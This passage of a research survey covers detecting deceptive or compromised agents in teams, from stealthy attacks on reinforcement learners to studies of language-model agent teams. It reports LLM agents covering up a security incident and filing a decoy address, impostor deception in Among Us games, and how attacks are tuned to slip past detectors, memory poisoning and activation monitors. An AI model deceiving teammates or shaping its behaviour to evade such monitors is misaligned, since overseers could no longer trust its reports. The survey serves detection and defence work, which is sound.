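The CUSUM method approaches this limit. The formula allows for an attack that starts at an unknown time, which the count of 66 claims does not. For the 15% liar at the corridor, allowing one false alarm per 1,000 claims gives a delay of about 98 claims. Allowing one per million gives a delay of about 197, so making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay.

Russo and Proutiere tested their attack on a simulated inventory with uncertain demand. Suppose a shop orders ten items and an attacker changes the order to seven. The manager finds less stock than expected, but a few extra customers would have had the same effect. Among attacks that reduced the victim's reward by similar amounts, the one that limited the information rate took about three times as long to detect as one that limited each change to three units.

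The stealthier attack chose its changes at random. An attack with a fixed response to each situation was much less flexible. As Russo and Proutiere raised the penalty for being detectable, the fixed attack's information rate stayed near 0.56 and then dropped abruptly to 0. They also proved that, in a class of linear systems, the best attack with normally distributed random changes does better than the best fixed one.

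A designer can also use the method. For any given loss, it finds the attack that minimizes an upper bound on the information rate. The designer can then compare policies and choose one under which a damaging attack would be easier to detect.

### False observations that fit together

Franzmeyer and colleagues consider an attacker that controls what an agent sees. The agent acts as the checker, testing whether its observations are consistent with one another and with its own actions.

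A simple example of an illusory attack has one step and two possible situations, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The agent has to choose the right action for the situation. An attacker that always shows the wrong situation reduces the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0, but it also reverses the two frequencies. A "perfect" illusory attack always lies in the rarer situation and lies half the time in the more common one. This attack does slightly less harm, leaving the agent an expected reward of 1/6, but it is undetectable because the agent sees both situations with their normal probabilities.

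They extended this to four simulated control tasks. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The perfect attack first shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting position, which is just as likely as the real one. Each later observation comes from a simulation that starts at the false position and responds to the agent's actions. If the real pole leans left, the agent sees one leaning right and moves the cart to catch it, so the pole it sees recovers while the real one falls.

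They also trained attacks that only had to keep the KL divergence low. The victim had a detector tuned to flag 3% of normal episodes. The table gives the victim's reward, with the share of episodes the detector flagged in brackets.

| Task | No attack | Standard attack | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
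| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

Requiring exact imitation barely weakened the attack in CartPole, where the perfect attack removed 94% of the reward. In Hopper it removed only 29%, while the learned attack did far more damage and still escaped the detector. But Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted the learned attacks to that detector's sensitivity, so a better detector might catch them. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of normal episodes but none of the attacked ones. That difference is a sign of an attack, and a detector that also looked for unusually regular behaviour might have picked it up.

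Ten graduate students tried to notice the attacks. They watched a normal video of each of two tasks, then judged whether 42 short clips showed the same systems as those videos. They called 34% of normal clips suspicious, compared with 32% of those with a learned illusory attack and more than 80% of those with either of two standard attacks. The 34% and 32% rates were not significantly different, though a study this small could easily have missed a modest difference. The CartPole clips were also only ten frames long.

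The illusory attacker in these experiments controls every observation and can simulate the environment. A deceptive teammate usually controls only its own claims and actions, so it has to keep its story consistent with what others see. The teammate most resembles that attacker when it is the checker's only source of information about a place.

### Rewarding an agent for false beliefs

A deceptive agent can learn to deceive a particular observer instead of imitating honest behaviour in general. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison and colleagues, 2022) introduces Rescue the General, a game in which players must cooperate without knowing who is on their side, as in Werewolf or Among Us. One set of agents learned from the game's ordinary rewards, and another also received an internal reward for deceptive actions. In the paper's model of deception, called Bayesian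 belief manipulation, the observer uses Bayes' rule to infer a player's role.

Suppose a robot in the corridor example reports "blocked" at clear corridors, and its reward is the fall in the checker's log odds against it. If the checker tests only for the careless liar, the robot gains 2.25 each time it waits and loses 2.89 each time it advances. Copying the policy exactly would earn an average of 1.99 per claim, less than always waiting. The robot could therefore learn to always wait, which would make it look more honest to this checker than an honest robot does. A checker that also tested for robots that always wait would have strong evidence against it after 90 claims.

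### What each kind of imitation leaves uncovered

The best response depends on which part of honest behaviour the liar fails to match.

| What the liar matches | What can still expose it |
|---|---|
| Actions, but only approximately | Many claims and an accurately known policy |
| Actions exactly, but with too many false claims | The frequency of its claims, or a team target it causes the team to miss |
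| Both claims and actions exactly | Evidence about the claimed fact that the liar doesn't control |
| Individual moves of a known kind of agent, but not their overall pattern | A comparison with whole sequences of that agent's behaviour |

### Looking in the corridor

Only evidence about the corridor itself can expose a robot that imitates honest claims and actions exactly. Suppose a second robot inspects the corridor right after a "blocked" report and is wrong 2% of the time. It finds a clear corridor with probability 0.98 if the report is false and 0.02 if it is true, so a clear finding is 49 times as likely when the report is false. Two contradictions give odds of 2,401 to 1. If the team inspects one "blocked" report in ten, chosen at random, a robot whose "blocked" reports are all false reaches those odds after about 21 reports on average, however well its actions match them.

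The robot must not know which reports the team will inspect, or it will lie only about the others. Wardega and colleagues' hijacked robots used a known timetable of sightings in the same way. The team must also inspect promptly. If one obstacle in five has moved away by the time the second robot arrives, honest reports often look false too, and the ratio falls from 49 to about 4.6.

An inspection also catches an honest robot that reports an obstacle and waits because one of its sensors has failed, but can't distinguish that robot from the imitator.

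Franzmeyer and colleagues similarly doubt that software alone can stop automated attacks, and call for hardware and system-level defences, including better protection of the channels that carry observations. An extra sensor helps only if the attacker can't falsify its readings too.

### When a missed target names the culprit

If a team's success depends only on behaviour that the checker can see, an exact imitator can't make the team fail more often than usual, because more frequent failure would be a visible difference. A liar that causes visible harm has therefore departed from honest behaviour somewhere in the record.

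*Identifying the Deviator* (Alon, Gunby, He, Shmaya and Solan, 2022) proves that an observer can also identify the agent responsible for such a departure. Each player in a group has a rule, possibly random, for choosing actions. If all of them follow their rules, the group almost certainly reaches a given target. If one player's deviation makes the group miss the target, an outside observer can name that player with only a small chance of blaming an innocent one. The observer uses a "blame function", which assigns a culprit to every course of play that misses the target.

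Their opening question concerns Alice and Bob, who are each supposed to toss a fair coin. A simple version shows how an observer can assign blame even when each set of results looks fair. Suppose they toss once per round for 1,000 rounds, and the target is for Alice's coin to match Bob's previous one between 400 and 600 times. Two fair coins would miss this target less than once in a billion attempts. If Alice secretly copies Bob's previous result every time, both coins still come up heads about half the time, but hers matches his previous one in every round. The observer blames Alice because a fair toss by her would match Bob's previous result only half the time, whatever he did.

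In the corridor example, this reply works against a robot that imitates every action but reports "blocked" too often. If the extra detours make the team miss a deadline it would otherwise almost certainly have met, the observer can look for the robot whose reports depart from its rule. If the delay depends on whether the corridors were really clear, the observer also has to check whether they were.

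The theorem requires the observer to know every player's rule and see the whole course of play, and it allows at most one player to deviate. It can't identify a deviator while the team keeps reaching its target, so a liar that causes losses too small to prevent this goes undetected. It also doesn't distinguish deception from a fault, since a faulty robot departs from its rule too. *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring* (2017) notes that a single deviation may be hard to detect, while repeated ones may expose the culprit.

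If players see less, they may learn that somebody deviated without learning who. *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (2017) gives an example with three players who see only their own actions and a shared signal. When the signal is green, the second player knows that the first or the third has deviated, but not which, so her response has to punish both. The innocent player can help her, because each of the two knows whether she deviated herself.

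*Repeated Games with Tail-Measurable Payoffs* (2022) uses the blame function to build agreements in which the other players punish whoever it identifies. They hold that player close to the lowest payoff they can force on it, which removes the incentive to deviate.

### Behaviour that no known agent would produce

A checker may also fail because the liar isn't among the possibilities it considers. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that model each other's reasoning. (This is not the Alon of the coin-tossing result.) An agent that models others to a fixed depth can't represent an opponent that reasons one step further and predicts the agent, but it may still notice that the opponent's behaviour fits none of its models.

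They tested this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way; if it refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver believes the sender either makes random offers or is one of two types of bargainer. It should refuse low offers from a bargainer to get better ones later, but accept anything from a random sender, because refusing won't change the next offer.

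A more sophisticated sender exploits this by opening with a fairly high offer. A bargainer would rarely make such an offer, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. The sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's type.

Bayes' rule doesn't correct the mistake. A random sender chooses each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability, so any particular run of low offers is as probable as any other sequence of the same length. Yet the chance that a random sender makes 11 offers in a row of 0.2 or less is under one in a million. The receiver could detect this by comparing the likelihoods of the offers under a random sender and a greedy one, but its list of possible senders doesn't include a greedy sender of this kind.

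The ℵ-mechanism adds two checks for each kind of sender the receiver knows:

1. It simulates 200 sequences of offers from that kind of sender and compresses each with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. If the real sequence compresses much more or less than the simulated ones, it is too repetitive or too irregular to be typical.
2. It simulates the total reward the receiver should have earned by now and tests whether the real total falls within the expected range.

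A kind of sender that fails either check stays ruled out for the rest of the game. *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version that compared each action's frequency with its expected frequency. This method works poorly when a sender's offers depend on earlier ones, so the later version compares whole sequences.

Once the receiver has ruled out every known kind of sender, it refuses all further offers. Refusing costs both players money, but the sender can predict it and has a reason to avoid triggering it. In a second game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the agent instead chooses the action that limits its worst possible loss.

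The threat did not stop the sender from posing as a random sender, but it made the sender vary its offers and keep the receiver's total within the allowed range for longer. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. Against the sender willing to accept less for itself, the best settings raised the receiver's average reward from 0.1 to about 0.2 per round, while others cut it by more than half. Against the more demanding sender, the receiver did better than 0.1 only with the loosest settings tested. The other settings ended cooperation early, which hurt both sides.

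Even the loosest settings wrongly rejected a truly random sender in a little under half of games, and the strictest did so in almost all of them. Repeated testing probably explains much of this. If the permitted range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, an honest sender has a 20% chance of falling outside it at any one check, and a single failure means permanent rejection. The sequential test that rejects when a product of likelihood ratios reaches 1/α avoids that problem, but it needs an explicit alternative hypothesis, which the receiver lacks here.

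Deeper models of their opponents would give agents more alternatives to consider, but can also create false positives. Alon reports in *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* that agents with deeper models resist manipulation better but may also see intentions behind random or harmless behaviour.

The ℵ-mechanism works against a liar that copies individual moves but would lose too much by copying their overall pattern or consequences. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect imitator would escape it. The mechanism's punishment also suits bargaining better than cooperation. A broken robot won't respond to a threat, and a team that shares one reward harms itself when it stops cooperating. Such a team would do better to respond to the alarm by sending a second robot to inspect the corridor.

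## Language-model teammates, 2025 and 2026

A team of language models divides a task, such as repairing a program or resolving a customer's complaint, among several agents. Each agent is a model with written instructions and software tools. It reads its teammates' messages, reasons in text and then calls a tool, for example to search a database or run a test. A teammate that reads "all tests passed" usually hasn't seen the test results, so it depends on the report as the robots depended on reports about the corridor. But the software around the agents often records the results, and that record can be used to check the report, much as a second robot could be sent to check the corridor.

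### Three substitutes for a known policy

Claims in these teams are free text. A claim such as "The build looks healthy" mixes an observation with a judgement, so the checker has to identify what the sender claims to have seen before working out how the sender should act. Actions are tool calls, and the checker should count differently worded commands as one action if they have the same effect.

The policy is harder to specify. It consists of an instruction and a model whose behaviour varies between runs on the same input. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, but many lines of reasoning can lead to the same tool call, and there are far too many to sum over to get the probability of that call. A checker therefore needs a substitute for π(a|m), such as the agent's written role, a rerun of the same model on the reported input, or statistics of normal runs.

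Like the highway rules, a written role limits what an agent may do. If the instructions require a reviewer to run the tests before approving a change, approving it without running them breaks the role. But most roles allow many actions, so the actions that follow a false claim often don't break the role. The checker also needs to know which instructions apply. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people or organizations and kept their instructions private. In some scenarios, a private memo told an agent to cover up part of a security incident. A teammate that judged this agent by an ordinary investigator's role would have used the wrong policy.

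Rerunning the teammate's model is the closest counterpart to Piazza and Behzadan's check, in which the checker fed a teammate's claim into its own copy of the policy. Suppose an agent that prepares software releases reports that all tests passed, then edits the code instead of publishing it. The checker runs the same model 20 times with the same instructions and conversation, inserting a passing test result each time. The model edits the code in one run, so π(a|m) is about 5%. In another 20 runs with a failing result, it edits the code 16 times, or 80%. The likelihood ratio for a failing result over a passing one is 0.8/0.05 = 16.

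That estimate is rough, because one edit in 20 runs could plausibly come from a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Even if the 80% is exact, the ratio could be as low as 3. Ten edits in 200 runs would narrow the plausible rate to between 2.4% and 9%, and the ratio to between about 9 and 33. The checker also needs the same version of the model and everything else the agent had read, since an unreported message could explain the edit.

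The closest experiment to this is a replay method in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which restarts a failed run from a suspected step to find the cause of the failure. It uses the logged input rather than the input an agent claimed to have received, so it doesn't test whether the agent's action fits its claim.

A checker does not need the instructions or a copy of the model if it has records of many runs in which every agent worked properly. It flags behaviour that differs from those runs, much as Kazari and colleagues' detector does for learned policies. Behaviour on a new kind of task can differ as much as a fault does, so the checker may flag that too.

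### Checking a claim against the log

A log of tool outputs often makes these substitutes unnecessary. If an agent reports that all tests passed and the log contains three failures, the report is false whatever the agent does next. Checking the log also works against an agent that imitates honest behaviour exactly, as long as the surrounding software writes the log and the agent can't change it.

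Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios in areas such as legal work, customer records, software releases and contract negotiations. Each agent ran in its own isolated container with private documents and tools. They evaluated each run by what the environment recorded, whether the final product was correct, and how each agent behaved towards the others.

One agent preparing an antitrust document wrote that it had not reviewed an expert report because nobody had provided it. A teammate had the report, but the agent had never contacted that teammate. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an outside observer needs the environment's log to tell this mistake from a deliberate lie. The log records what the agent had received and whom it had asked. If it showed that the agent had opened the report, ignorance could not explain the statement, though a model error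 still could.

Logs also have limits. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that gaps in a log can make a truthful agent appear to have invented something. A tool can also return a wrong result, which the log then records. A statement such as "this contract is low risk" has no log entry to compare it with.

The agents themselves made little use of such evidence. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no recorded run in which an agent fetched a document again or repeated a query to test a peer's factual claim, although some agents redid calculations. Agents that noticed a contradiction often failed to act on it. One shopping agent read a merchant's message that an item would be back in stock in 18 days, noted that a warehouse record listed available units, and still abandoned the purchase. Claims got a proper check only where the system enforced one, such as an automatic comparison of two results.

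These findings come mostly from automated labelling, which may have missed some checks, and Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims about which failures occur, not how often. The findings still suggest that designers shouldn't rely on agents to check each other unprompted. *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) proposes building the check into the message system. Agents attach evidence such as tool outputs, verified citations or signed sensor readings to their messages, and a router tests whether each item is valid. The receiver can then treat validated evidence differently from text that is merely persuasive.

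### When an agent's reasoning and actions disagree

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for common failures in seven popular systems for building teams of language models. Human experts developed a taxonomy, MAST, from about 150 recorded runs. It has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate verification. The experts' agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Cemri and colleagues then applied the taxonomy to more than 1,600 runs.

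One of the 14 is a mismatch between reasoning and action, which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) defines as stated reasoning that contradicts what the agent does. For example, an agent might reason that a file is out of date and then send it anyway. This mismatch accounted for 13.2% of the failures in the larger set. Only pointless repetition of earlier steps was more common, at 15.7%.

The mismatch in MAST resembles the one that the consistency check looks for, but MAST compares an agent's action with its reasoning, which teammates may never see, while the consistency check compares the action with a reported observation. An agent can reason correctly from a false claim, or report an observation truthfully and then act against its own reasoning.

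A checker could produce false positives on failures like these, because the agents' words and actions diverged even though they had ordinary tasks and no reason to mislead anyone. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* attributes the mismatch to a common design in which the model has to plan and act at the same time. The 13.2% is a share of all failures, so it can't serve as a false positive rate, which would be the chance that an honest agent's next action contradicts its words.

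The mismatch also has more than one cause. *LumiMAS* (2025), which describes a system for monitoring agent teams in real time, associates it with hallucination, where a model makes something up unprompted, and with memory poisoning, where an attacker plants false information in an agent's stored notes.

### Finding the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the cause of a team's failure as the earliest decisive mistake in the run. An agent's mistake is decisive if the team would have succeeded had that agent acted correctly at that step and the rest of the run proceeded correctly from there.

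Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failure logs from 127 systems, and three experts labelled the responsible agent and step in each. This took more than 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels. The researchers then had GPT-4o do the same task in three ways: it read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table gives averages calculated from their published results.

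| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

One method was best at identifying the faulty agent, and another was best at identifying the faulty step. Reading the whole log helped the model compare agents, but it found the faulty step less often than guessing would. Accuracy also fell as logs got longer, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps the methods almost never found the exact step. They did better when Zhang and colleagues pooled the results. In one hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, so a team may be able to find a persistently faulty agent even if most individual verdicts are unreliable.

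The logs in that dataset contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimated that this makes at least 21% of the cases impossible to attribute reliably. They built TraceElephant, a new set of 220 failures that also records each agent's inputs and the system's design. They kept the software so that others could rerun it. The next table gives the results for a method in which a language model, given the correct answer to the task, searches the log for evidence.

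| Available evidence | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| Full log and replay | 67% | 33% |

Inputs made a large difference because an output that looks like a mistake may be a reasonable response to bad information. Replay added only three percentage points at the step level. Without the correct answer, the figures for the full log and replay fell to 61% and 28%. Newer models or later methods, such as the one in *DCFA* (2026), may do better.

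The two datasets use different rules for assigning blame. Zhang and colleagues blame the agent that made the earliest decisive mistake, while Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if it had the job of catching the mistake and missed it. If a researcher agent makes a false claim and a reviewer accepts it, the second rule blames the reviewer, so a method could score perfectly without naming the agent that made the claim. Both datasets also leave out successful runs, so they exclude any false claim that did too little harm to make the team fail.

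Human judgement is also an imperfect standard here. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), all three annotators chose the same faulty point in 73.9% of cases, and at least two agreed in 95.9%. In *MAESTRO* (2026), model judges given identical inputs also sometimes disagreed about why a run had failed.

### Messages as evidence of what the sender believes

Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Model Agents*, propose a way to catch honest errors before anyone acts on them, whereas attribution starts after the damage is done. They consider a mobile phone network run by several language-model agents. After an outage, thousands of devices try to reconnect to one cell, and their requests block ordinary data traffic. An agent that monitors only data traffic measures almost none and reports that the cell is idle. An energy-saving agent then switches off part of the cell's capacity,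 which turns the congestion into an outage.

The measurement is accurate and the report is sincere, so the consistency check would pass the sender. Chergui and colleagues instead treat the message as evidence of how the sender reasons. Each agent has a hidden "type" that covers its prior expectations, how much weight it gives to new evidence, which measurements it receives, and how it turns beliefs into messages. Many types could produce the same message, so the receiver updates its estimate of the type over a series of messages. It also works out what an unbiased agent with the sender's measurements should have believed, and scores the message accordingly:

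trust score = confidence the sender expresses / distance from the expected belief

The simulation used five small language models of a billion parameters each. Only one sender, the Mobility Manager, was trained to recognize a flood of reconnections. The receiver and the other three senders took the cell to be idle. The table gives averages over 80 rounds.

| Sender | Correct | Expressed confidence | Distance from expected belief | Trust weight |
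|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility Manager | Yes | 40.0 | 6.7 | 0.45 |
| Energy Saver | No | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.17 |
| Slice Guardian | No | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.16 |
| Anomaly Detector | No | 2.9 | 12.0 | 0.04 |

The receiver chose the right action in every trial, but in only 5% of trials when it used the messages without estimating what each sender should have believed. A filter that rejected senders merely for disagreeing would have favored all three mistaken senders over the correct one.

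In the table, two of the mistaken senders were closer to the expected belief than the Mobility Manager, but the Mobility Manager earned the most trust because it expressed about 12 times as much confidence. A confidently wrong sender would get the same advantage. Chergui and colleagues suggest grading agents over time on whether their confidence is justified, but report no test of this. The results come from one arrangement of agents, none of which was trying to mislead the others.

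### Agents with a reason to deceive

For senders with different goals, Chergui and colleagues turn to an established result in economics by Crawford and Sobel. If a claim costs nothing to make and nobody can verify it, a rational receiver expects a biased sender to exaggerate. The sender can then credibly distinguish only a limited number of levels:

N = −½ + ½ √(1 + 2/Δ), rounded up

Here Δ is the distance between the two agents' preferred actions. At Δ = 0.05, the sender can convey three levels, such as low, medium and high. At 0.1 it can convey two, and from 0.25 upwards only one, so its messages carry no information. A reliable log relaxes this limit by making the sender's claims verifiable.

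The cover-up scenarios of Shekkizhar and colleagues include agents that deceive because they were instructed to. In one case, an agent received proof of which computer an attack had come from, along with a decoy address. It followed its private memo and filed the decoy. Its message history showed that it had seen the true address, so a checker with that history wouldn't have needed to infer anything from its later behaviour.

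Mirakhor (2026), in the Carnegie Mellon thesis *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how well models detect and carry out deception in a version of the game Among Us. Crewmates do tasks on a spaceship while impostors secretly kill them. Between rounds of play, the players meet, give alibis and vote on whom to eject. The simulator records where everyone went, so Mirakhor could compare each alibi with the player's actual movements, though the other players saw only some of those movements. Mirakhor ran more than 8,700 games with 21 models and asked the players at fixed points in each meeting what they believed about one another.

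When different models played each other, a model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with its skill at identifying impostors (0.81). Its rating as an impostor correlated only weakly with how well it deceived the others (0.22), and somewhat more with how well it survived (0.47). An impostor's wins are therefore poor evidence that it misled anyone. When each model played against copies of itself, every model scored below zero on deceptive skill. Larger open models were better at detecting impostors than smaller ones, but no better at deceiving.

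These correlations rank the models but don't measure how often crewmates accused an innocent player. Other results suggest that honest players were hard to judge. The hallucination rate among crewmates was 26.3% before Mirakhor added a step that checks statements against a player's record, and 7.8% afterwards. When honest players say false things as often as they did before this check, a false alibi is weak evidence that the speaker is an impostor. Removing structured debate lowered the accuracy of crewmates' votes by 21.6 percentage points.

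Every crewmate knows from the rules of the game that somebody is lying. An agent in an ordinary team gets no such warning, and the agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied accepted their peers' claims without checking them. A model's skill at finding an impostor may therefore be weak evidence of whether it will become suspicious on its own.

### Signals inside the model

Whoever runs a model can look beyond its messages and tool calls to its activations, the numbers that the network computes while producing a response. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, use these numbers as the statistics of normal runs. Their detector, AcMAS, works as follows:

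1. It collects the activations of the model's final layer at the end of each response in known normal runs.
2. It scales each set of activations to the same length and averages them into a prototype of normal reasoning.
3. For each new response, it calculates 1 minus the cosine similarity between the activations and the prototype, which is 0 if they point in the same direction.
4. It flags the agent if this distance exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.12 worked best, which corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees.

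The tests of AcMAS covered misleading instructions hidden in ordinary-looking questions, manipulated tool outputs and false information planted in agents' memories. AcMAS had F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.95 and false positive rates of 4% to 7%. The best competing method, which analyses the pattern of messages between agents, scored 0.69 to 0.74 when the agents worked in synchronized rounds and 0.41 to 0.46 when they didn't. About 50 normal runs were enough to build a good prototype, though performance dropped at first when the agents moved to a new kind of task.

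The tests had up to 40% of agents under attack, and an F1 score depends on that share. If compromised agents were as rare as the 10 liars among 1,000 robots in the earlier example, most flagged agents would be normal, and removing them all could do more harm than the attack. AcMAS instead shifts a flagged agent's activations back towards the prototype and has it respond again. On one task that required five specialized agents, teams using this correction produced a final answer, right or wrong, in 96% of runs, compared with 68% for the competing method, which isolates suspected agents.

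The attacks were deliberate, but the attacked agents were not necessarily deceptive. An agent with a planted falsehood in its memory may repeat it without intending to deceive, much as a robot with a broken sensor reports false readings. These results therefore don't show that AcMAS would detect a model that has accurate information and misreports it. Xu and colleagues also leave open how well AcMAS would work against attackers that adapt to it.

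An ordinary teammate couldn't run this test anyway. It receives messages and may see some tool calls, but only whoever runs the sender's model can read the activations. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't read them either, so Xu and colleagues recommend the method for open models that an organization runs on its own machines.
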